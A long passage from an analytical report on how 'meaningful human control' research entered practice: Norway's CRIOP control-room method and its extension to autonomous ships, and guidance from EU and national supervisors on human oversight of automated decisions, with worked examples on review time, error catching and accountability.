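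Authorities have to treat applicants alike and stay within the rules, so they can't refuse a car because it falls short of a theory of responsibility, but they can ask for evidence that it is as safe as the systems already on sale. Traficom did this when it asked whether the system would "impair the driver's actual ability to control the vehicle" compared with those systems. Researchers could turn that question into a test in which ordinary owners, after some weeks with the car, have to take the wheel during an unexpected swerve on a closed track or in a simulator. If the EU committee approves Tesla's system, the Commission will have to adapt Regulation 171 to it over the following two years, which is enough time to run such a test and propose a clause based on the result.

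## Getting the research into industrial control rooms and ships

The vehicle rules addressed some of the Delft researchers' concerns without using their concept. In Norway's oil and gas industry, researchers added the term "meaningful human control" to a method that companies had used for decades to check their control rooms. Engineers now come across the term in their ordinary work, though its meaning has narrowed.

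### A method the industry already had

CRIOP (Crisis Intervention and Operability analysis) is a procedure for checking whether people in a control centre can handle everything from normal running to an emergency. The research organisation SINTEF maintains it. In the current handbook, *CRIOP* (2025), Johnsen, Thieme and colleagues trace the method to a project that three oil companies supported between 1985 and 1990. Norsk Hydro then used it for eight offshore installations. SINTEF revised the method heavily in 2003, which may be why some accounts date its use from then.

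Much of the work consists of going through seven checklists, which cover general questions, control and safety systems, job organisation, layout, the working environment, procedures, and training. For one item, the group checks whether an operator can reach communication equipment such as the radio, telephones and intercom from her workplace. It answers yes, no or not applicable, and names someone to deal with any shortcoming.

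The checklists cover what Johnsen and colleagues call "work as imagined", the work as designers and managers expect people to do it. To find out how people really do it, the group also works through possible incidents in a scenario analysis. Experienced operators need to take part, since a designer may not know, for example, that everyone on the night shift silences a certain alarm.

A leader trained in human factors, ideally from outside both companies, runs the meetings. The group includes two or three control-room operators, an instrument engineer, a process engineer and a human factors specialist. They usually meet for two to five days, and the whole analysis takes 10 to 30 workdays, including preparation and the report.

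Johnsen and colleagues recommend an analysis during conceptual design, another during detailed design and a third after a year of operation. In their illustration, a change that costs $10 to $100 in the analysis phase costs $10,000 to $100,000 once the plant is running. The figures are only indicative, but moving a wall is clearly cheaper on a drawing than in a finished control room. But a contractor working to a fixed budget has a reason to keep the analysis narrow. The handbook therefore advises the parties to agree beforehand how they will record disagreements and any safety problems outside the agreed scope.

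### An alarm from an unmanned platform

A scenario analysis has four steps: choose a realistic incident, draw it as a timeline, identify the critical decisions, and examine each decision and the barriers that could stop the incident from getting worse. In a hypothetical example, an operator on shore supervises three unmanned gas platforms at night, and one of them starts to leak just after a dip in the power supply. The group doing the analysis draws the timeline on a long sheet of paper on the wall.

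| Minute | On the platform | In the control centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A gas detector passes its alarm limit | The alarm appears among 14 others caused by the power dip |
| 2 | Gas spreads | The operator notices the gas alarm |
| 4 | Gas spreads | She opens the camera picture, which has frozen |
| 7 | A second detector passes its limit | She concludes that the leak is real |
| 9 | Gas spreads | She decides to shut the platform down |
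| 10 | The valves close | She calls the emergency team |

The critical decisions are whether to believe the alarm and whether to stop production. For each, the group asks whether the operator could see what was wrong, interpret it, choose a response and carry it out. Suppose the gas can reach an ignition source after six minutes. A clearer alarm display might save her a minute and a half, and a working camera another two. Even with both, the valves would close after six and a half minutes, which is too late.

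The group therefore needs a remedy that doesn't depend on her speed. The handbook ranks remedies by how well they usually work, from best to worst: removing the hazard, replacing it with something safer, technical measures such as better alarms, training and procedures, and protective equipment. The designers could keep sources of ignition away from the gas, or have the platform shut down automatically when a detector's reading passes its limit.

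The group also asks what would happen if circumstances were slightly different, for instance if the data link failed or another platform needed attention. Suppose each platform raises an alarm that needs the operator's full attention about once every five hours, and each alarm takes her ten minutes to handle. With three platforms, the chance that another one raises an alarm while she is handling the first is about 6 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent with ten platforms. The real risk is probably higher, because a storm can cause trouble on several platforms at once.

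### The MAS project

The update of CRIOP came out of the MAS project, *Meaningful Human Control of digitalization in safety critical systems*. SINTEF's funding application, *MAS*, defines meaningful human control as the whole system's ability to give operators the information, knowledge and possibilities they need to monitor and control an operation safely. The system must do this in all conditions, including unexpected failures, and within the limits of what people can do. The application cites Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, but its definition doesn't mention responsibility.

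They started from five problems, which they had identified with the industry and its regulator:

- Users sometimes do not understand what is going on behind the systems they operate.
- Companies concentrate on technology and give too little support to safety-critical tasks that people in different places share.
- Some automation has succeeded because its designers worked from users' needs, but there is little systematic research on the reasons.
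- Offshore workplaces are often so complex that people follow rules poorly and misjudge risks, and investigators tend to name this as the cause without asking why it happened.
- Accident investigators seldom examine human factors or poor design, so companies learn little for the next system.

The researchers chose participatory action research, in which they and the people affected by a problem define it together, try out changes and discuss the results. They planned interviews, gradual trials of new methods, and workshops for problems that involve many parties. Thirty per cent of the budget was for improving CRIOP and validating the methods in use. TU Delft, SINTEF's partner on the white paper about vehicles, joined the core team and brought its experience from the driving project.

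There is some evidence that this way of working can make a workplace safer. Collisions and injuries on offshore supply vessels rose in 2000, and one person died. Researchers, crews, managers and authorities then formed a "Captains' Forum" to work on the causes, and according to Johnsen and colleagues the accident figures improved significantly. Some improvement was likely anyway after an unusually bad year, so it is hard to say how much the forum contributed.

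The application describes the Norwegian petroleum industry's tradition of cooperation between companies, the workforce and the state as a strength, but it names no union as a partner. The steering group consisted of three oil companies (Aker BP, Equinor and Vår Energi) and SINTEF, and the researchers planned to interview regulators. Control-room operators do take part in each CRIOP analysis, but there they assess one particular control room. A union might have asked a more basic question, such as whether one person should supervise three platforms.

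SINTEF's project page, also titled *MAS*, lists three main results: the updated CRIOP, methods for identifying safety-critical tasks, and principles for human-centred design. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) explains how these fit together. In a safety-critical task analysis, specialists take a task in which a mistake could have serious consequences, break it into steps, and work out what information people need at each step and where they could go wrong. The results help designers decide what to put on the screens, what to write in the procedures and who should do what. Johnsen and Park also advise designers to consider people, technology and organisation together from the start, keep screens consistent and test the system with its users.

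The applicants considered CRIOP's scenario timelines too simple for complex automation and wanted to see whether a newer method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, could complement them. That plan seems to have changed, since the 2025 handbook still uses the timeline. Keeping it may be sensible, because the applicants also called it excellent for communicating with users, and operators are unlikely to correct a diagram they can't follow.

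### What changed, and who has used it

SINTEF's *CRIOP 2025* (2025), a letter to users of the method, reports 20 new questions and 12 that the team removed or merged with others. It also gives the background to the new ones:

| New question, shortened | Background given by SINTEF |
|---|---|
| Does the system support meaningful human control? | Norwegian petroleum regulations, the control-room standard ISO 11064 and Article 14 of the AI Act |
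| Can operators understand what the AI is doing and why, and easily take over? | Article 14 of the AI Act |
| Does the centre control several facilities? | A request from Equinor |
| Can operators grasp the situation at a glance? | IEC 63303, a standard on screens and other interfaces |
| Has anyone systematically explored how people really do the work? | Norwegian regulations and industry guidance |

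The question that mentions meaningful human control is the hardest to answer with a yes or no. A group could tick "yes" because the operator has a stop button. The more specific questions make this less likely, and the handbook suggests using realistic user tests and scenario analysis to check for meaningful human control.

SINTEF describes three uses of the new version. At Neptun Deep, a partly unmanned gas platform in the Black Sea, the group found that equipment suppliers had not standardised their interfaces, and someone took up the problem. For Estelle, an autonomous passenger ferry in Stockholm, a group examined plans for a remote operation centre. In a project on driverless freight vehicles, the team saved time by using a large language model to pick out about 20 relevant questions and five difficult situations. The model could omit an important question without anyone noticing, so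 the handbook requires people to check its choices.

The Neptun Deep case comes closest to the fifth level of uptake, a changed design. But SINTEF attributes the discovery to the new questions on interfaces. Those questions come from an engineering standard and could have been added without the concept of meaningful human control. All three accounts come from the project team. SINTEF's partner at Neptun Deep, the Dublin professor M.C. Leva, has since written a book chapter with Johnsen, so even this outside participant is not entirely independent.

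The application also states that the Norwegian industry uses CRIOP daily. Assuming 230 working days a year, companies would need to hold between 46 and 115 workshops of two to five days each year for one to be in progress every day. If preparation and report writing count as use, 8 to 23 analyses a year would be enough. The handbook's history names ten Norwegian installations between 1990 and 2024, though it may be far from complete. An undated SINTEF poster lists five other consultancies that offer CRIOP analyses, which suggests that there is a market for them. Regular use is therefore plausible, but neither the poster nor the history shows that it is daily.

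### What the regulator asks for

The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil) supervises safety in the petroleum industry. Its rules mostly state the result a company has to achieve, and its guidelines refer to standards the company can use to achieve it. As with the EU's harmonised standards, a company that uses another method has to justify it. Most companies prefer to follow the standards, according to *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), a report for Havtil by the certification company DNV.

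This gives a method like CRIOP a good chance of being adopted even if no law names it. In 1997 the Norwegian industry standard NORSOK S-002 recommended CRIOP as a preferred method. A few years later the then regulator added human factors, ISO 11064 and systematic user involvement to its rules. CRIOP follows the design phases of ISO 11064, so a CRIOP analysis helps a company show that it has met the standard's requirements. SINTEF states on its poster that a company "may" need a method like CRIOP to comply with safety regulations, which is weaker than a requirement to use CRIOP itself.

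SINTEF has also revised the method to keep up with the rules. According to the change history in an earlier edition (SINTEF, 2024), the 2003 version updated the checklists to match new regulations, alarm guidelines and ISO 11064. The 2025 version does the same with the AI Act. Johnsen and Park cite a British finding from 2015 that rules requiring attention to human factors had a permanent effect on companies' willingness to consider human factors. If that is right, a researcher may achieve more by connecting a proposal to an existing rule than by persuading companies one at a time.

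As background to its question on meaningful human control, SINTEF lists Norwegian rules on human-centred design, new technology and the presentation of information. On the six levels of uptake, the concept has therefore entered a text and a test that companies use, but they use the test by choice or to help meet other requirements. There may soon be an opportunity to go further. In late 2024, Markussen and colleagues found no petroleum-specific standard or guideline on the safe use of AI, and recommended that companies write one together.

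It is harder to show that CRIOP has improved what happens in control rooms. Havtil still found serious deficiencies in how control rooms and drillers' cabins handled alarms after CRIOP had been in use for more than 30 years. This doesn't show that CRIOP fails, because many of these rooms may never have had a CRIOP analysis, or may have changed a great deal since. Testing its effect would require comparing alarm records or incidents at similar installations with and without a CRIOP analysis.

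### Ten minutes to understand a crisis

The gas leak timeline ended after ten minutes, a figure taken from Johnsen and Park, who report that in a crisis it "can take 10 minutes to observe, understand and act correctly". The CRIOP handbook's definition of meaningful human control also gives ten minutes as the time to react.

Johnsen and Park based their findings on published research, accidents and discussions with experts, not on an experiment that timed many operators. Accident data probably overstate how long people take, because an operator who understands a problem at once often prevents an accident, and investigators never hear about it. A designer would also need to know how much the times vary. If the typical operator takes ten minutes, a system that allows exactly ten gives half of operators too little time.

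Other figures show how much the time depends on the task. In 2009, the pilots of US Airways Flight 1549 lost both engines and landed on the Hudson River. Johnsen and colleagues put their decision time at two minutes, and treat this as an exceptional minimum for experienced people with an excellent cockpit. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that drivers often need about 27 seconds to recover from another activity before they take over an automated car. UN Regulation 157 normally allows ten seconds, so some drivers would still be recovering when the car began to stop.

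Ten minutes is a rough estimate, but it is useful for dividing work between people and machines. If harm can follow within two minutes, designers should not count on an operator to prevent it. They need to add automatic protection, slow the process or remove the hazard. If harm takes an hour, an operator with the right information has time to investigate and ask a colleague. For times in between, the group has to test the task with real operators. Nuclear engineers already design this way. Under German rules, for example, a plant should be able to cope with many kinds of accident for 30 minutes before its staff have to act.

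AI makes it harder to say when the ten minutes begin. Markussen and colleagues warn that an alarm may not sound when an algorithm encounters a situation it wasn't trained for. The operator must then notice from other information that something is wrong, which takes time and a deep understanding of the process. They consider this understanding more important in most cases than knowing how the AI works. Even an operator who has it can find a small deviation hard to spot, so they recommend that the industry look for ways to detect dangerous conditions automatically. Such a detector should not rely on the same software or data as the AI, since one fault could then cause errors in both.

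### From platforms to ships

The shore centres from which people supervise autonomous ships have much in common with those for unmanned platforms, and researchers began to adapt CRIOP for them several years ago. *Adopting the CRIOP Framework as an Interdisciplinary Risk Analysis Method* (2021) proposes using the method to assess shore centres for unmanned ships. With the Stockholm ferry, researchers had a chance to apply it to an actual vessel.

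Early projects needed such a method. *Improving Safety by Learning from Automation in Transport Systems*, by Hoem, Johnsen and colleagues, describes AutoFerry, an experimental passenger ferry in Trondheim. At the start of 2021, its developers said a person could intervene from a control centre, but the project had no such centre and no established plan for who should operate the ferry or how they should intervene in an emergency. A small-scale version had already run into the harbour when the system that kept it in position failed.

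That accident matters because a ship, like a platform, may not be able to wait for a person. In ten minutes, a city ferry at 5 knots covers about 1.5 kilometres, which is longer than many crossings, and a cargo ship at 15 knots covers about 4.6 kilometres. The obvious fallback for a ferry is to stop and hold its position until someone on shore understands the problem, but the failure on the small AutoFerry affected the system it would need to do that.

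Moving the operator ashore can also lead to new mistakes. Hoem and colleagues cite American figures of 50 to 100 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours for large drones, compared with one for aircraft with a pilot on board. Immature technology explains part of the difference, but badly designed screens and controls on the ground were among the main causes. For ships, they recommend defining an "operational envelope", which states the situations a ship must be able to handle and whether the automation or a person is responsible for each. This would have exposed the gap in AutoFerry's plans before the ferry carried passengers.

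The Norwegian project MIDAS, short for *Humans in Future Maritime Operations*, is now taking this work to the shipping industry. Its partners include the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), SINTEF, DNV and three industry clusters. DNV may matter most for getting the research adopted, because it writes technical rules for ships and checks whether ships meet them. If it added a requirement on the time a remote operator needs, shipbuilders would have to take it into account.

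MIDAS initiated and funded a book, *Safety by Design*, which came out in June 2026 and is free to read online. CRC Press's page for the book lists 19 chapters on subjects such as remote ferry operation, alarms, workload and accident investigation. One editor works for Equinor and another for the ship equipment maker Kongsberg Maritime, so the book has readers in industry from the start. In *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*, an Ocean Autonomy Cluster article based on the second chapter, the safety researcher Gunhild Sætren argues that an emergency button alone gives people only symbolic control, and that they also need authority, awareness of the situation and time.

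It is too early to say whether the book has changed anyone's practice. *Book Review* (Aarset, 2026), published in the trade magazine The Maritime Executive, praises the book's practical value, but Aarset is a communications adviser for a company that develops industry clusters. Much of the review also matches Ocean Autonomy Cluster's announcement, *New book puts humans at the centre of autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, word for word, so it is better evidence of MIDAS's publicity than of how readers received the book.

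The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, is still developing rules for autonomous ships. It first issued interim guidelines for trials, which cover safe staffing and the screens and controls people use. It later planned a voluntary code for May 2026 and a mandatory one by July 2030, to take effect in 2032. In the years between the two codes, researchers could collect evidence from ships that follow the voluntary one.

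In 2023 an IMO working group agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master, who might be ashore and might be responsible for several ships at once. This partly meets the tracing condition, since there would always be a named person who knew they were responsible. But a master with five ships could face the same problem as the operator with several platforms. If two ships need her within ten minutes, she may have to answer for one she had no time to help.

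### What the concept lost

Hoem and colleagues still treated responsibility as part of the concept when they wrote about transport. They took the term from the weapons debate because it addressed the responsibility gap, and argued that people should remain in control of relevant decisions and responsible for them. They added that the responsible person might be a designer or manufacturer. Johnsen and Park's 2025 definition, the ability of a system "to be controlled by humans to avoid accidents" within the limits of human abilities, does not require anyone to be responsible for what the system does.

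On the gas platform, an automatic shutdown that prevented explosions would satisfy this definition. A Delft philosopher would also want to know who had set the gas limit that triggers it. Suppose a production manager had raised the limit to avoid needless stops, without understanding how fast gas spreads on that platform, and the engineers who did understand this had assumed that the manager had taken advice. The system could run for years without an accident, and a CRIOP group might find nothing wrong with the operator's screens, but nobody would meet the tracing condition.

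The tracking condition has narrowed too, because the only human reason left in the definition is avoiding accidents. This matters little on a gas platform, where almost everyone agrees that an explosion is the worst outcome. But it would make the concept nearly useless for hiring software, which can treat thousands of applicants unfairly without causing what a safety engineer would call an accident.

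Safety researchers have good reason to be wary of assigning responsibility, because people who expect punishment tend to hide their mistakes, and then nobody learns from them. Johnsen and Park put learning before blame and point to European aviation law as a model. It says that front-line staff should not be punished for actions in keeping with their training and experience, though gross negligence and deliberate violations are still not tolerated. This rule agrees with the Delft view that it is unfair to blame people who could not have done better. But the law mainly protects the operator, whereas tracing is also used to find the designer or manager who should have known.

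If nobody looks for that person, responsibility may fall on the operator by default. Saghafian and colleagues observe that operators will ultimately be responsible for the consequences even as they become less involved and understand less of what the system is doing. They ask what this implies for design standards but do not answer, and the definition their project started with gave them little help in doing so.

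Some narrowing was probably necessary. A group of engineers and operators can find out in a few days whether an alarm is visible, but not whether it would be fair to blame someone after an explosion. Oil companies were also on the steering group, and they might have been less willing to open their control rooms to researchers who wanted to establish who would be to blame. The project's main recommendations, such as analysing tasks and testing with users, are older than the concept of meaningful human control and didn't need a theory of responsibility. The concept's clearest contribution may have been to help secure public money to update a method that its users already trusted.

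Yet CRIOP could have kept more of the tracing condition with little extra effort. Its checklists already include a person to follow up each shortcoming, and one of the handbook's ten key questions concerns the division of responsibilities. Another question could cover who approved the limits at which the system acts by itself, and whether that person understands the consequences and knows that they must answer for them. SINTEF plans to revise CRIOP every year and invites changes already tried in practice. A researcher could test this question in a single workshop and propose it for the next edition.

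## Getting the research into supervisors' guidance

In Norway, a safety regulator's guidelines helped a research method spread, although no law named it. Data protection and AI supervisors are now issuing guidance on human oversight, and some of it draws directly on research. Supervisors can publish guidance without a vote by national bodies, and organisations that already use automated systems want to know how supervisors interpret the law long before a standard is ready.

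The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) in March 2025 and took comments by email until 6 April. It released the final version on 23 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The process took less than five months, while EN 18286 needed a year just to get from an agreed draft to citation.

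Researchers can also contribute to supervisors' guidance more easily, because they don't have to join a national committee. The Dutch authority invited feedback from anyone, and Adam Harkens submitted *Response to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (Dutch DPA) Consultation on 'Meaningful Human Intervention'* (Harkens, 2025).

### What guidance can and cannot compel

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) records that several people who commented on the Dutch draft asked what legal status it would have. Such guidance isn't binding, and a court can disagree with it, but it interprets a binding law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The restriction doesn't apply if a person intervenes meaningfully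 before the decision. Merely confirming what the software proposes doesn't count as meaningful intervention, so the organisation would then need one of a few legal exceptions.

The EU's Court of Justice took a strict view of this in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company Schufa. According to a government document for the Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house of the Dutch parliament, the court ruled that a decision on someone's application counts as automated if it depends mainly on an automatically generated probability score, even if a human takes the final decision. A bank therefore can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign every refusal. It has to show that the employee's judgment meaningfully affects the decision, and supervisors can use guidance to explain what evidence they expect.

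### Twelve assumptions about overseers

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, held an event on human oversight with Karlstad University in September 2024. A year later, it published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a TechDispatch briefing based on what it had learned. The EDPS stresses that the briefing offers no legal interpretation. Most of it examines twelve assumptions that organisations make about human oversight, each with a case in which the assumption failed.

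| Assumption | Case the EDPS uses against it |
|---|---|
| The system will only meet the conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky in 2016 |
| It will hand over to a person in unusual cases | A British symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgment | Radiologists read mammograms less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong |
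| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham often followed a risk score when deciding what to do with suspects |
| Overseers have the authority to decide | Advisers on England's 2020 exam grades had no power to change the algorithm |
| People and machines do better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override a system they did not understand |
| Overseers have the means to override | Polish job-centre advisers could change a profile but had too much work and too little training |
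| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose worse treatments when wrong advice came with a simple explanation |
| Oversight makes up for a system's defects | Doctors lacked the time and tools to challenge IBM's cancer treatment software |
| Overseers know what to do | Basque judges and police were unsure how to use scores for domestic violence risk |
| They are able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching a television show when it killed a pedestrian |
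| They want to reduce the risks | Australian welfare staff passed automated debt notices unchecked because managers wanted volume |

The quality of this evidence varies. The mammogram study tested 27 radiologists on 50 images, the treatment study involved 220 clinicians, and both measured what happened when the AI was wrong. The account of IBM's software relies on a post on the blogging site Medium. The EDPS chose cases in which oversight failed, so the cases can't show how often it fails. They are most useful as a list of claims that an organisation should have to prove. If a hospital tells an auditor that its doctors would notice a bad recommendation, the auditor can ask for evidence.

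The EDPS draws much of its argument from research on automation. It quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that designers automate a task because a machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it well. It also uses Ben Wagner's term "quasi-automation" for cases where people add little to a machine's decision. Its bibliography includes one work with "meaningful human control" in the title, but not the papers that set out Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory or the four properties proposed by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues.

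The EDPS borrows most directly from Sterz and colleagues, taking their definition of oversight and their four conditions for its effectiveness, but it changes one condition. Sterz and colleagues require self-control, which includes staying attentive. The EDPS instead requires "agency", meaning that the overseer can override the system when appropriate. This largely repeats the condition that the system should let her intervene. The EDPS discusses attention elsewhere in the briefing, but a reader who copied only the four conditions into a company policy would leave it out. Researchers whose work a supervisor adopts should ask to see the wording before publication.

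### What the EDPS recommends

The EDPS wants organisations to give overseers stable jobs, enough time and training that includes examples of the system's failures. It also wants systems to have clear screens and explain their decisions. It acknowledges that research on explanations conflicts, citing one study which found that they reduced overreliance and another which found that they could increase it. The EDPS also suggests that overseers judge a case before they see the system's answer. Schlicker and colleagues tested this measure on heart sounds and found that it did not improve performance overall.

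For important decisions it recommends the "four-eyes principle", under which two people check each case, one after the other or separately. The overseer in the earlier constructed example caught 60 per cent of errors and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of correct outputs. If two such people worked independently and either could raise a flag, they would catch 1 − 0.4², or 84 per cent, of errors, and wrongly flag 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent, of correct outputs. But their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since both look at the same screen. Suppose that ten of every 50 errors do not show on it. Each person still catches 30, which is 75 per cent of the 40 visible errors, but together they catch only 37 or 38, which is about 75 per cent of all 50. To catch the other ten, the organisation has to change what the screen shows.

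When there are too many decisions to check them all, people can review a sample. The EDPS warns that this review happens after the decisions have taken effect and may miss errors that affect a small group. In a random sample of 500 benefit decisions, a group that makes up 1 per cent of claimants would appear about five times, too few to show whether the system treats it worse. The EDPS therefore recommends choosing samples that represent different groups and checking more of the risky or uncertain cases.

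The EDPS agrees with the Delft researchers that overseers should not become scapegoats. It wants investigators to ask why the system gave a controller too many alerts instead of why she missed one. This "systemic accountability" is fairer to her, but it could also leave nobody answerable for the number of alerts. The tracing condition would require the organisation to name the person who approved that number.

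### Spain's guide to a standard that did not exist

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, wrote a guide for companies that have to comply with Article 14 of the AI Act. The guide came out of a trial programme in which companies and authorities worked through the Act together, and its latest revision is from 10 December 2025. AESIA calls it non-binding and plans to update it as the standards develop. The guide lets companies start early, but it goes out of date quickly. For example, it lists the controllability specification ISO/IEC TS 8200 as still in preparation, although ISO had published it the year before.

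Under AESIA's guide, the provider builds the screens, the stop mechanism and the means to correct an output. The deployer decides how much autonomy the system gets, writes the procedures, and tests whether the system supports them. For most high-risk uses, AESIA recommends that a person approve each action before it takes effect, even when there are many of them. In its example of an insulin pump, a doctor validates or adjusts every dose the system proposes. A doctor who had 200 patients on four doses a day and spent one minute on each dose would need more than 13 hours a day. The guide has no advice on how long a check should take or what to do when the checks take more time than the reviewer has.

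The most concrete measure in AESIA's guidance is a "forced error" mode. The provider adds a function that produces wrong outputs on purpose, and the deployer uses it to see whether the people overseeing the system notice. For example, an insulin system might give doctors an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. AESIA allows this only in test environments, because a planted error in real use could harm someone. The EDPS, by contrast, praises airport scanners that show staff fictional threats during ordinary work. AESIA's rule is sensible for insulin, but it means the doctors will know about the test.

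The guide ends with a list of 32 documents that could help a company show that it complies. Twenty are for the provider, 11 for the deployer and one for both. Twenty-four of the 32 concern other articles of the Act, such as those on data and cybersecurity. The list includes a manual for the forced-error mode but no record of the results, so a company could assemble all 32 documents and still have no evidence that its overseers catch errors.

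### The three documents compared

| | Dutch authority (March 2025 draft) | EDPS | AESIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The overseer may overrule the algorithm, and does so when necessary | She can override it without fearing consequences at work | She approves each action in most high-risk uses, and can stop the system |
| Time | No fixed minimum, but questions about minutes per case and daily targets | Enough for the kind of decision | No advice on the length of a check |
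| Knowledge | A general grasp of the algorithm and basic statistics, or a team that has both kinds of expertise | The system's limits, examples of failures, and expertise in the subject | Training for everyone involved, followed by an assessment |
| Proof that oversight works | Compare her own decisions with the algorithm's, and mix in random cases | Regular external audits | Planted errors before release |

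The Dutch questions about review time are the most useful. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens declines to set a minimum time per case because cases differ, but it asks how many cases an assessor handles and whether she has a target. If she must finish 60 cases in a seven-hour day, she has seven minutes for each. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, she can do only 35. An inspector could find this shortfall by checking the target and observing a few cases, without an experiment.

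The Dutch draft also comes closest to the tracking condition, because it includes the question of what the overseer can take into account that the algorithm cannot. A system might flag a payment as fraud because of a misplaced comma, or mark down a warehouse worker who clocked in late after going to the dentist. The overseer needs access to such facts and permission to act on them. The authority adds that people have their own biases, so giving them more to consider doesn't always improve the decision.

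The supervisors disagree about responsibility. AESIA wants a system's users to know that they have final responsibility for a decision. The Dutch authority warns that holding an assessor accountable for a wrong decision may discourage her from challenging the algorithm. Both have a point, and AESIA's is consistent with tracing, which requires people to know that they are answerable. An organisation could reconcile the two by reviewing a sample of the outputs the assessor accepts as well as her overrides.

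Neither the EDPS nor AESIA specifies how many errors an overseer may miss. The EDPS calls for standard measures of performance, which nobody has yet agreed on. Researchers could probably contribute most to these measures, because a supervisor can add a tested measure to the next edition of its guidance without reopening a standard.

### Does oversight make bad systems acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight can do harm. People often cannot correct an algorithm in the way they are supposed to under these policies. But the policies still reassure everyone that a person is in charge, so an agency can introduce a flawed system that it might otherwise have had to reject. If Green is right, good guidance could make matters worse, because an agency that follows it looks more trustworthy.

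Whether human oversight makes it easier to introduce a more harmful system depends on what the system replaces. A benefits office might decide 100,000 claims a year with software that gets 5 per cent wrong. If overseers catch 60 per cent of the 5,000 errors and spoil no correct decisions, 2,000 errors remain. If caseworkers without the software would have made 1,500 errors, the overseers have made it easier to introduce a system that harms 500 more people. The office makes 1,000 fewer errors if the caseworkers would have made 3,000. An agency that cites human oversight in defence of its software should therefore have to publish this comparison, and few could do so without a trial.

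Supervisors have taken up some of Green's concern. The EDPS warns that relying on overseers as the last safeguard "risks legitimizing defective and controversial systems". It suggests public evaluation and approval before a system goes into use, and thinks organisations should reject some systems outright, such as emotion recognition in recruitment. The Dutch authority also cites Green's 2022 paper, in a footnote on human discretion. Its draft doesn't address whether an algorithm suits a particular process, though it warns that a long list of questions about oversight can hide that a decision is unethical in itself.

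Johann Laux's answer, published in 2023, is to design oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent, biased or self-interested. He borrows the idea of "institutionalised distrust" from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building in checks on those who hold power. The EDPS summarises Laux's six principles, which might look like this in the benefits office:

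- Justification: The office publishes a report on why it needs the software and what it expects from it.
- Periodic mandates: Overseers or auditors serve for a limited time, so that they don't grow too close to the office or its supplier.
- Collective decisions: Several people share the oversight.
- Limited competence: No single body controls all of it.
- Accountability in law: Claimants can challenge the office in court.
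- Transparency: The office discloses how the oversight works and the results of any tests.

These principles have drawbacks. An overseer who has spent a year learning how the software fails may have to leave just as she becomes good at noticing its failures. The principles also help less when everyone inside the organisation wants the same thing. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, and the EDPS reports that the participants were no more likely to follow a fair AI system's recommendations than an unfair one's. They also tended to put their company's interests before fairness. Adding colleagues to a committee would not correct that, so the courts and the claimants' own complaints are the most valuable parts of Laux's design.

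Laux doesn't claim that distrust would make AI risk-free, and he answers only part of Green's objection. An agency with a duty to justify the software would have to explain itself, but it could still go ahead after a weak explanation unless someone outside the agency could refuse permission.

### Do organisations follow the guidance?

Audits show that some overseers rarely disagree with the machine, but such figures mean little unless the auditor also knows how often the machine was wrong. Spanish police use an algorithm called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence, and the EDPS reports an external audit which found that officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. A perfect officer would have done the same if the algorithm was right 95 per cent of the time. But if it was right only 80 per cent of the time, officers who overrode it in 5 per cent of cases failed to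 correct at least three-quarters of its errors.

The obstacle was clearer in the Polish job centres, where some local managers discouraged or forbade advisers from changing the algorithm's classification because they feared scrutiny from above. An authority could have found this out by asking the advisers, as the Dutch draft recommends when it tells organisations to check whether assessors feel free to challenge the algorithm. But Poland dropped its system in 2019, so the case shows why guidance is needed but not whether it works.

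The Dutch tax administration, the Belastingdienst, is an early test of the guidance. In October 2024 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that the administration could select tax returns for extra checks automatically, without a specific law, if it dealt with the risk of discrimination and a person intervened meaningfully before any significant consequences. In March 2025 the authority asked the administration how it used such tools. On 8 August, 16 days after publishing its final guidance, the authority sent the administration its findings. *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) applies the guidance to those findings.

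The administration used more than 100 selection tools, the oldest from the mid-1990s. It reported human intervention for more than three-quarters of them and none for nearly 15 per cent, and did not know for a few. These self-reported figures show only whether a person was involved. The authority told the administration to find out whether the involvement was meaningful, by checking whether staff have all the relevant information, understand roughly how a tool selects returns, and can and do overrule it. Time pressure or a confusing system alone could make a decision count as solely automated. The lack of human intervention was not necessarily unlawful, because some of the tools may not lead to a significant decision.

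Even careful inspectors could not have corrected some of the problems. For more than half the tools, the administration had based the selection criteria on general experience or kept no record of where they came from. In one case that reached the Amsterdam court of appeal in 2023, software had selected a woman's return because of a correction in an earlier year and a high deduction for care costs relative to her income. Even if inspectors treated every such return fairly, a chronically ill person would still be checked year after year. The authority therefore asked the administration to review the criteria and recommended comparing the selected returns with a random sample.

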